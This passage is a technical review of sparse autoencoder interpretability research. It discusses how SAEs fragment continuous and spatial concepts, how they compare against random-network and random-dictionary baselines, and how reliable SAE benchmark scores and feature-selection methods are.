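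AbsTopK did better than TopK and JumpReLU across four language models and seven tasks that involved detecting or changing concepts. It also matched or exceeded a standard method that computes a concept's direction from labelled examples. This suggests that many useful directions have two meaningful ends.

But allowing negative activations could merge unrelated features. For example, if a network stores two rare features as $h = f_1 - f_2$, AbsTopK could represent both with a single latent. Banning negative activations therefore splits true opposites into two latents, but it also correctly separates unrelated features that share a line.

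In image models, concepts can also break up across space. These models divide an image into small patches, and an SAE usually describes each patch separately. A latent for grass may then be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents are active instead. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini and colleagues trace part of this problem to the training objective. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves an ordinary SAE's loss unchanged, so the loss does not favour a latent that covers a connected region over one that covers scattered pieces. Yet in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than random patches from the same image did.

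Spatial-SAE describes each patch as the sum of a smooth part, which should agree with neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On artificial data, it recovered the known concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its latents matched labelled concepts better and covered more connected regions for all four sparsity rules tested. The reconstructions were less accurate, mostly in fine spatial detail.

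The artificial data favoured this method, because the researchers generated them from the same combination of smooth and local parts that the SAE assumes. The connected regions in DINOv2 are also weak evidence by themselves, because the training objective rewards agreement between neighbours. The better match with labelled concepts is more convincing, because the SAE did not use the labels in training.

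## What happens to quantities that vary by degree?

Temperature, age and formality vary by degree, so recording only whether they are present leaves out most of the information. An SAE can lose this variation within a single latent when the sparsity rule deletes weak responses, which makes a gradual response seem all-or-nothing. It can also lose the variation across latents by splitting a continuous range into pieces, each with its own latent.

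### Weak responses within one latent

Suppose a latent's drive rises with the temperature described in a text. The values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a threshold sets everything below 0.7 to zero. The latent's activation is then the same for freezing and mild weather, and even the best possible estimate of temperature from it would miss about a third of the variation. A researcher who examines only the top tenth of the texts sees only values above 0.9, so the latent seems to stand for "hot weather".

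A fixed threshold removes the same part of the range every time, but TopK's cut-off depends on the other latents, so it may keep a drive of 0.5 in a simple sentence and set it to zero in a complicated one.

Bricken and colleagues measured how the meaning of their Arabic latent changed with the strength of its activation. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens on which the latent's activation exceeds 5, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Most of the weakest activations are therefore on something else, but Arabic is still almost 200 times as common among them as in the training data, where it makes up only 0.13% of tokens.

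Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern more generally. An annotator rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from 11 intervals of activation strength. Examples from the stronger intervals fitted the proposed interpretations better. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you examine only their top examples.

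Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a similar case in a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. In the top 70% of its activation range, one latent responded to documentation inside Python code. Below that, it also responded to various texts unrelated to code.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists three possible causes of weak responses like these in a latent that anticipates a repetition of the word "board". The researchers' test for the concept may be too narrow, the features' directions may overlap, or the dictionary may be too small, so that its latents also help to represent missing features. Bricken and colleagues' DNA latent shows how a test can be too narrow. The latent was right in all but two of the examples where it disagreed with a simple test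 for DNA sequences.

Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the problem by forcing every activation to be either 0 or 1. On a small language model, this raised the latents' average interpretability score but made the reconstruction worse. Some latents in the binary version were also active very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, whereas no latent in the ordinary version was active on more than 10%. These frequent latents were hard to interpret, and when the researchers weighted each score by how often the latent was active, the ordinary version scored slightly higher. In a single run on a larger model, however, the binary version scored higher even with the weighting.

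Quirke and colleagues suspect that polysemanticity cannot be eliminated and reappears elsewhere when a method suppresses it. A less drastic explanation for its reappearance is that activation strength carries useful information, which other latents must supply once that information is lost. Quirke and colleagues also say that some concepts are best expressed as continuous values.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* compares whole distributions of activations for different concepts instead of focusing on strong examples. On two language models, SAEs separated the concepts better than the models' own neurons did. This is some evidence that latents are cleaner across their whole range. But responses deleted by the sparsity rule count as zeros in the comparison, which could by itself increase the separation.

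### Fifty variables or a thousand animals

Cutting a range into pieces can also misrepresent what a network computes. In a thought experiment from an online forum, a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty draw the animal those numbers describe. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find "giraffe" and "elephant", because one active latent can then replace fifty in describing a drawing. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers don't represent giraffes as a category. They use only the fifty numbers, so the right values would make them draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none.

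An ordinary intervention would not expose the mistake. Activating the "giraffe" latent sets all fifty numbers to a giraffe's values, so the network draws a giraffe, just as it would if it used animal categories. A more informative test would be to set the numbers halfway between a giraffe's and an elephant's and see whether the network draws something in between.

One reply to this example was that language models perform many tasks, only a few of which matter for any given text. A dictionary of limited size has to cover all of them. It may not have room for separate latents for a thousand animals, in which case fifty general latents would be better. This is a good reason to doubt that SAEs always divide ranges this finely, although this reason weakens as dictionaries grow.

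*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a version in which the network uses both descriptions. A language model stores a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, which correspond to attributes. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, and others respond to furriness, for example to predict an allergic reaction. The animal features alone add up to the whole activation vector, and so do the attribute features, so including both gives twice the vector. Halving all the activations would correct the total, but the latents would no longer equal the quantities that the circuits read. No dictionary can therefore have all 1,050 features as latents with the right activations.

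Another participant objected that the attributes are the real units, since an elephant in this network is only a combination of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits still respond specifically to the elephant direction, and that describing those circuits in terms of attributes would make them look much more complicated than they are. Without experiments, these examples show only what a network could do.

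### A steering test on real activations

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for continuous quantities in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it sentences that differed mainly in one quantity and plotted the activations of layer 19 along their main directions of variation. Days of the week formed a loop, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. They call these curved, low-dimensional shapes manifolds.

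To test whether position on a shape affects the output, the researchers moved activations along the shape. For temperature, they used sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They divided the range of temperatures into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and marked 5 to 10 evenly spaced points between neighboring averages. They then took a sentence with a temperature in the middle of the range, shifted its activations to each point in turn, and let the model continue after the words "which is". The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and predictably from point to point.

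This is good evidence that the model uses position on the shape. It is weaker evidence that the model treats temperature as continuous, because a network's output probabilities always change smoothly if its activations do. The averages would also produce the right words in the right order even if each bin were a separate category. The test used no SAE, so it doesn't show how a dictionary would describe what the network represents.

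### Capture, shattering and dilution

In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, an SAE captures a shape if one small group of latents, $S$, can reconstruct every point on it:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is any point on the shape and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. The group may have at most as many latents as the space containing the shape has dimensions. For a circle, the limit is two because the circle lies in a plane, even though one angle is enough to specify a point on it.

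An SAE that doesn't capture a shape may instead tile it with latents that each cover one stretch. Tiling can be shattering, where the stretches barely overlap, or dilution, where several latents cover much of the same region.

| | Latents used for the whole shape | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | few | all of them |
| Shattering | many | one or very few |
| Dilution | many | a subset that changes gradually along the shape |

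A circle shows why sparsity encourages tiling. Suppose a network represents the time of the week as a point on a circle of radius one, centred on the SAE's constant offset. Because activations can't be negative, the SAE needs at least three atoms to capture the circle, instead of two perpendicular ones. With three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart, each latent is inactive on a third of the circle.

With seven atoms, one for each day, and only one latent active at a time, the dictionary explains 93.5% of the variance. The seven latents are monosemantic, and the boundaries between them fall at midnight, although nothing changes abruptly there. Competitive learning similarly divides an evenly filled line into separate segments.

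The same pressure exists without a limit on the number of active latents. If two neighbouring latents can be active together, both the three atoms and the seven reconstruct every point exactly. But the average total activity is 1.65 with three atoms and 1.07 with seven, because closer neighbours cancel less of each other's length. A penalty on total activity therefore favours the seven, and would favour fourteen even more.

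Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains a group of atoms that spans exactly the right space, its atoms satisfy the overlap bound from recovery theory, and an idealised encoder replaces the SAE's own. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce such a group, and the circle suggests that it often won't.

### Forty-eight known shapes

They first tested these ideas on artificial data built from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled all 48 shapes to the same size, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus very slight noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents each and limits ranging from 3 to 25 active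 latents per input.

To measure capture, they chose a few atoms for each shape, one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variation. They then discarded the rest and checked how well the chosen atoms reconstructed the shape's contribution to the input. A score near 1 would indicate capture if they had used no more atoms than the shape's space has dimensions.

Capture was best with a limit of about 4. With a stricter limit, the same latents were used for unrelated shapes. Looser limits led to dilution, with many redundant latents active at each point. The evidence that capture declines below 4 is weak, since the only smaller limit tested was 3.

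The peak at 4 is also surprising because the shapes need between one and four dimensions each, about 2.6 on average, so four shapes together need about ten active latents for full capture. A limit of 4 allows only one latent per shape on average, so even the best score in this test was well short of full capture on every input. A different measure, based on which latents are active together, separated the shapes most clearly at limits of about 8 to 16, which fits the shapes' dimensions better.

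This test was fairly easy in one respect, because the 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions in total and could have fit in the 128 available without superposition. They overlapped only because their orientations were random. So fragmentation doesn't require a network to store far more than it has room for.

### Five kinds of SAE on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis included only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance.

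None of this produced compact capture. On average across shapes and SAE types, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the shape's dimension. The ban on negative activations can't explain much of this, since it requires only one extra latent per shape. But nobody knows exactly which part of a real activation vector belongs to temperature or time, so some of the extra latents may have represented other differences between the sentences.

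Individual latents responded to limited stretches of the shapes. Bhalla and colleagues plotted latents' activations against the year and found smooth, overlapping local curves. In most SAEs, some latents carried information about the decade, while others followed the last digit and became active every ten years. Some of these pieces may not be arbitrary, since a model that reads years as text could well represent the last digit separately. For the days of the week, different latents responded to different days in every type of SAE they plotted. The borders between these latents followed angles in TopK SAEs and were flat in L1 SAEs, as expected from the shapes of those encoders' active regions.

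The L1 SAE neither ranks its latents nor limits how many can be active, yet it still fragmented the shapes, so hard winner selection cannot be the only cause. All five types reward sparsity, forbid negative activations and give each latent a single direction. The experiment doesn't separate these influences, but the circle shows that a sparsity penalty and non-negative activations are enough to favour local latents.

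SpaDE, a distance-based SAE, uses another kind of competition that has a more basic problem with quantities that vary together. Its activations sum to one, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of learned points. If every input combines a time with a temperature, each point has to represent a particular pair, such as "warm evening". Bhalla and colleagues prove that when two shapes lie in perpendicular spaces and the second stays away from zero, none of these points can lie close to the first shape. An ordinary SAE adds separate contributions, so it can at least describe the two quantities with different latents.

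An SAE that fragments a shape can still preserve it. If the reconstruction is accurate, the position on the shape must be recoverable from the latents together, even though no single latent is enough to determine it. Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs had quite different atoms but represented positions on the same shape in very similar ways. A researcher who examined the latents one at a time could describe each one clearly and still not notice that they formed a loop.

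### Local tuning in the brain

Some neurons have similar tuning. Place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and their combined activity indicates where it is. Cells in the visual cortex similarly divide up the range of edge orientations. A latent that responds to a few neighbouring years is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because local tuning can be a real code for a continuous quantity.

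Place cells, unlike SAE latents, are part of the system that uses the code. Other cells receive their spikes, whereas Llama's next layer receives the activation vector and not the SAE's latents. Local curves in an SAE could describe a local code in the network, or they could result from the sparsity that SAE training encourages.

A small number of directions described the shapes in Llama's activations well, whereas narrow tuning would have spread the curves over many dimensions. This favours the view that the SAEs introduced at least some of the narrowness. The smoothness of the plots would not be enough to show this, because the combined activity of many narrowly tuned cells also traces a smooth curve.

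### Putting the pieces back together

If several latents share a shape, a researcher needs a way to find the group. Atoms that point in similar directions are an obvious place to start, but latents for distant parts of a shape may have very different atoms. Bhalla and colleagues instead use a model of which latents are active together, borrowed from the physics of magnets and known as the Ising model:

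$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i a_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} C_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of a pattern of activity $s$, where $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The term $a_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active, and the coupling $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly the activity of latents $i$ and $j$ is related after controlling for the other latents.

With two latents, each active on 10% of inputs, the coupling is zero if they are independent. It is about 0.7 if they are active together on 5% of inputs and about −0.6 if they are active together on 0.1%. Capture should produce positive couplings, because all the latents in the group are active together. Shattering should produce negative ones, because each latent replaces another. Dilution should produce a mixture. The method therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings and ignores the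 sign.

On artificial data, these groups matched the known shapes and preserved their geometry when decoded, even when the SAE had not captured the shapes compactly. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity using the three latents most relevant to each of colour, day and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the groups most clearly and seem to have done about equally well. Similarity between atoms did not separate them. The test was small, with only nine latents.

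They then applied the full method to a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which quantities to look for. It found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Still, they describe regrouping as an unreliable workaround. Latents that contribute to several shapes blur the groups, and the mixed couplings of a diluted shape do not form a clear group.

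Another approach is to build the groups into the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, in which small blocks of directions compete. An active block's activations can specify a position within its space, so one winning block can represent a whole circle. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds guidance from objects in images, but notes that a model's concepts may also be properties that different kinds of object share.

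Giving each unit more dimensions does not entirely prevent splitting. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea, 2026) found that the blocks still tiled shapes. Changing the rule that selects the winning blocks significantly reduced the splitting, so the form of competition matters, but splitting also occurs without a hard choice of winners.

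## Do clean features appear where the network has learned nothing?

Researchers can test whether a method creates clean features by applying it where there should be none. Statisticians call this comparison case a null model. If the method finds clean features there too, finding them in a trained network is weaker evidence that the network learned them. Researchers have used several null models for sparse dictionaries and similar methods, including pure noise, language models with random weights, and SAEs whose weights are partly random.

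### Spikes in noise

The worry is older than SAEs. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to separate mixed signals, such as the contributions of different brain regions to a magnetic recording. Mixtures of many independent signals tend to follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so ICA looks for directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen, Jaakko Särelä and Ricardo Vigário described "spikes and bumps" that ICA produces when it has too few samples. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) demonstrated spikes and bumps in artificial signals and in brain recordings. Spikes appear when samples are few or noise is strong, and bumps appear when slow fluctuations dominate the data. The strict ICA model cannot avoid the bumps.

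Spikes can appear in pure noise when a direction has as many adjustable numbers as there are samples. With 100 samples in 100 dimensions, the 100 numbers that define a direction can be chosen so that one sample measures 1 along it and every other sample measures 0. This direction looks like an extremely selective feature, but one exists for each of the 100 samples. With a million samples, the same 100 numbers would have to satisfy a million equations, which is almost never possible when the samples are noise.

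Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, proved a general version for Gaussian noise. If dimensions outnumber samples by an ever larger factor, then for any distribution, there is a direction along which the data can reproduce it. If the two grow in proportion, the data can still look non-Gaussian along some directions. If samples outnumber dimensions by an ever larger factor, the data look Gaussian along every direction. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, study which distributions are possible when the two grow in proportion.

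Bickel and colleagues found an exception for sparse directions, which use only a few of the original variables. Projections of the data onto these directions look Gaussian even when samples and dimensions grow in proportion. This exception doesn't cover SAEs, which limit the number of latents active on an input but let each atom use every dimension.

SAEs for language models, however, usually have plenty of data. With 100 million activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each, there are about 24,000 vectors per dimension, so pure noise would look nearly Gaussian in every direction. Rare latents are less protected from fitting noise. A latent that is active on one in ten million tokens has only about ten examples, and its atom could fit chance patterns in them.

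An SAE can also make noise look sparse even when data is plentiful. If a threshold removes everything below 2.5 standard deviations along a Gaussian direction, the resulting latent is active on only 0.6% of inputs, and this sparsity comes entirely from the threshold.

### Trained and random language models

A more realistic null model is a language model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In some, they replaced the weights with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix. They tried this with and without replacing the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. Another version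 used the model's weights from before its first training step.

The control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with a fresh random vector, so the word "cat" entered the network as a different vector every time it occurred.

The researchers' main SAEs used TopK with $k = 32$. To measure auto-interpretability, the researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE by giving a language model each latent's description and asking it whether marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. Random guessing would score 0.5.

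| Network | Does a token always enter as the same vector? | Interpretability score | Spread of activity over different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | yes | high | rises in later layers |
| Random weights | yes | similar to trained in larger models | low |
| Trained, with fresh noise for each token | no | near chance | high in all layers |

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, and their explained variance was broadly similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits the clear gap Bricken and colleagues found between trained and random one-layer models.

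The reason the gap narrows isn't obvious. The dictionaries had 64 latents per dimension, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries could have a separate latent for every token. But Heap and colleagues also varied the dictionary size on a model with 160 million parameters and got similar results, so dictionary size may not be the whole explanation.

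### Structure that random networks pass on

A random network is not an empty one. Even random embeddings give each token its own vector, and later layers may preserve much of that structure. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ holds their strengths, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. An SAE latent for the word "the" in a random network could therefore match a feature that is present in the activations, but this would not show that training put the feature there or that the network did anything useful with it.

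Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data, sparse sums and Gaussian noise, through a small untrained network and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. At the same explained variance, SAEs trained on the inputs needed much less activity to describe the sparse sums than the noise. On the outputs, the difference was much smaller, apparently because the random network had made even the noise easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their main result comes from structure that random networks preserve and how much from structure the networks add.

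They did find a measure that separated trained from random networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, its token entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has about 2.1. Heap and colleagues computed this entropy over each latent's strongest examples. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represented more abstract properties. In random models, latents each responded mainly to a single token, even in later layers.

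High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, since latents in the noise control had it too. Latents in the random networks usually weren't spread over many tokens, and those in the noise control lacked good descriptions, so a latent with both properties is better evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

In chess, by contrast, Heap and colleagues report that earlier work found SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the way that words are. A fork also depends on the relation between several pieces, so a network has to compute it, whereas a word's identity is already in the input.

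### What the noise control leaves open

The noise control shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give every latent a high score. It also shows that competition cannot produce a good text description when the activations have no consistent link to the text. But it doesn't show whether competition produces clean-looking latents from noise, because no description of the text could match those latents.

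Suppose a plane is filled with Gaussian noise that is equally strong in all directions, and an SAE has eight atoms spaced 45 degrees apart, with only one latent active at a time. Each latent then responds to one 45-degree sector, and together they explain 95% of the variance. Someone who knew the direction of each point could describe the latents perfectly as "north", "north-east" and so on, although the noise has no boundaries between these sectors. But the describer in Heap and colleagues' control is in the position of someone who sees only unrelated text attached to the points and has to guess.

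Heap and colleagues' random networks are more informative, because a text description can fit latents there. But similar scores in trained and random networks have at least two explanations. The SAE may have found real structure that both networks inherit from text, or TopK may have trimmed broad responses until they looked clean in both. Heap and colleagues used TopK in all their main comparisons, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

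### Random atoms and random encoders

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. If an SAE needs to learn the right directions to score well, these restricted versions should do much worse than a fully trained one. The table gives their average results over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | What stays random | What training can change | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
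|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | atoms | encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | atoms, approximately | encoder, and atoms within a limit | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | encoder weights | thresholds and atoms | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is how accurately a classifier predicts a concept, such as a profession, from the single most relevant latent. Guessing would give 0.5. For editing, a trained mask swaps latent values between words. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that Parisians speak French.

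Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 for probing came from the Frozen Decoder, which was poor at editing, and the 0.73 for editing came from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which was worse at probing.

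The parts that remained trainable also explain some of the success. An interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines had freely trainable encoders, so their latents could learn to respond to recognizable concepts even if their atoms were wrong. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the Frozen Decoder's atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so those atoms were not entirely arbitrary.

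Training can still move the Soft-Frozen Decoder's atoms much closer to a feature. Each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to about 37 degrees. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. An atom can therefore combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of the feature's direction, for a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. Without training, even the closest of the SAE's 73,728 random atoms would typically reach only about 0.09.

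Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen atom has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but a similarity of 0.6 could be enough to make an atom useful. Their tests with stricter limits are stronger evidence. If an atom must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it can reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Even under this limit, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

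The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline for testing whether dictionary learning can create clean features. Its latents measure activations along random directions, and training can adjust only their thresholds and atoms. About 30% of these latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE did much better, averaging 0.90, so learned encoder directions do matter. But a substantial minority of random directions could still look like fairly clean features.

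Competition probably helps make random latents look clean. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, the average latent responds to only 0.2% of tokens. A random direction may respond weakly to thousands of different words, but the sparsity rule removes all but the strongest 0.2% of those responses, which could come from a few groups of similar words. Korznikov and colleagues didn't report how the same random latents score at different levels of sparsity, which would test this explanation.

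### Does the effect require ranking?

If ranking latents against one another produced the strong baseline results, an SAE without ranking should show a larger gap between its trained and random versions. The obvious test is to compare BatchTopK with ReLU, but Korznikov and colleagues tabulate baseline results only for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, although their study included ReLU SAEs. JumpReLU doesn't rank latents either, so it is the closest substitute for ReLU.

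BatchTopK and JumpReLU gave similar results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For editing, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 with BatchTopK and 0.74 with JumpReLU, while the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 with both. For probing, the Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 with both. Explicit ranking therefore doesn't seem necessary for partly random SAEs to score well, but the weaker competition that all SAEs share through the reconstruction error may still contribute.

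The baselines were also less successful than the headline comparison suggests. In tests on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a partly random version. It was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. There were only three runs of each SAE, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions were equally good.

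Some of the results show a problem with the editing score. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, but it scored 0.485 for editing, while the fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing could score about 0.5. A small gap between two scores near that level is weak evidence of whether either SAE found useful features.

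As on artificial data, good reconstruction didn't require learned directions. One JumpReLU SAE's explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most atoms had barely moved from their random starting positions, and rose only to 0.86 by the end. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder mainly learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary.

### How much can the scores distinguish?

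The scores used in these comparisons may be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the main measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. To estimate the noise in each measure, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, also for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin calculated that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.016 for auto-interpretability, 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.004 for editing.

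By this standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability between the trained and partly random SAEs would be reliable, but the 0.03 gap in probing would not, though averaging over three seeds makes the probing comparison somewhat more precise. The 0.01 gap in editing exceeds the noise in the test. However, Korznikov and colleagues found much larger variation between seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05, so a repeatable measurement of one SAE may not show how well its training method usually performs.

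A repeatable score also doesn't necessarily measure the right thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. With one latent per probe, probing scores tracked dictionary quality reasonably well. For single features that the SAE had room to learn, the scores had a correlation of 0.70 with how closely the atoms matched the true directions. But when the probe could use 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on such features, even though the average similarity between atoms and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

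Spurious correlation removal also failed badly as a measure. It starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men, and scores an SAE by how much removing the latents associated with gender reduces the bias. At the usual setting, an ideal dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents instead of 10, better dictionaries tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64.

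Chanin could not check auto-interpretability or editing in this way, because both need real text or a real language model. So there is no comparable evidence that a higher auto-interpretability score means better recovery of known features.

A single comparison between similar SAEs can easily credit a new sparsity rule with an improvement that came from the random seed. This matters for claims that one form of competition produces cleaner latents than another. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best in each set of runs.

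### False discoveries among thousands of latents

Even with a reliable measure, a researcher who searches a large dictionary will find some latents that appear relevant to a topic by chance. If none of 32,000 latents were related to the topic, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about 1,600 false positives.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies should have the same correlations as the originals, but the method creates them without looking at the labels. They show how strong an association could appear by chance. A classifier receives both the originals and the copies, and each latent gets the score

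$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight for the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its weight for the copy. For an irrelevant latent, positive and negative scores are equally likely, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects latents with scores of at least $\tau$, the smallest value of $t$ for which

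$$\frac{1 + \text{number of } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept on average.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With $q$ set to 10%, the method selected 129 latents from the 512 with the highest average activation. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores.

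This is a sensible correction for searching many latents, but Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the selected quarter as genuine and the rest as noise or spurious correlations. A latent for place names could be a good feature and still have nothing to do with sentiment. Two latents that carry the same information about sentiment could also split the credit and both fall below the cut-off, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones.

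Its guarantee also requires copies that match the full distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar used Gaussian copies, but a sparse latent is exactly zero on most inputs. One of the highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of inputs. Seven of the top ten were active on more than half, so the test gives little evidence about the rare latents that SAEs are supposed to find.

Knockoffs use a different null model from a random network. They test whether a latent is associated with a label beyond what chance would produce. In a random network, a latent for the word "awful" could pass that test because the word predicts a negative review. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with a task doesn't establish a causal role. Knockoffs can therefore prevent some mistakes about which latents are relevant, but they can't show that the network learned or used them.

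### Higher scores from more sparsity

A more direct way to examine competition is to strengthen it and see what changes. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, added further sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs for three image models. An ordinary TopK SAE puts no direct pressure on activations that fall below the cut-off. One of the new penalties pushes these losing activations towards zero:

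$$\lambda \sum_{j\ \text{not selected}} a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is latent $j$'s activation before TopK. The sum includes only latents that TopK selects for some other image in the batch, because penalizing a latent that it never selects could make that latent permanently inactive.

This shifts some of the trimming from the TopK rule to the encoder. Where TopK used to hide a latent's weak responses to many images, the latent now learns not to respond to them. Keeping more than $k$ latents after training increased the reconstruction error of the ordinary SAEs but made little difference to the penalized ones, presumably because so little activity remained below the cut-off.

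Jacquier and colleagues measured monosemanticity by the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, giving more weight to stronger activations. Penalizing activations that lose the competition raised the average score in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and $k$, while reconstruction stayed about the same. The gain varied greatly: with $k = 32$ on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 for one model and from 0.498 to 0.526 for another.

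However, the score is not independent of the training method. The image similarities come from the same representation that the SAE divides, so a latent can score higher just by covering a more compact part of it. For example, if times of day were evenly spread, a latent for one hour would score higher than a latent for the whole morning because its times are closer together. Jacquier and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty that most improved this score while keeping reconstruction comparable.

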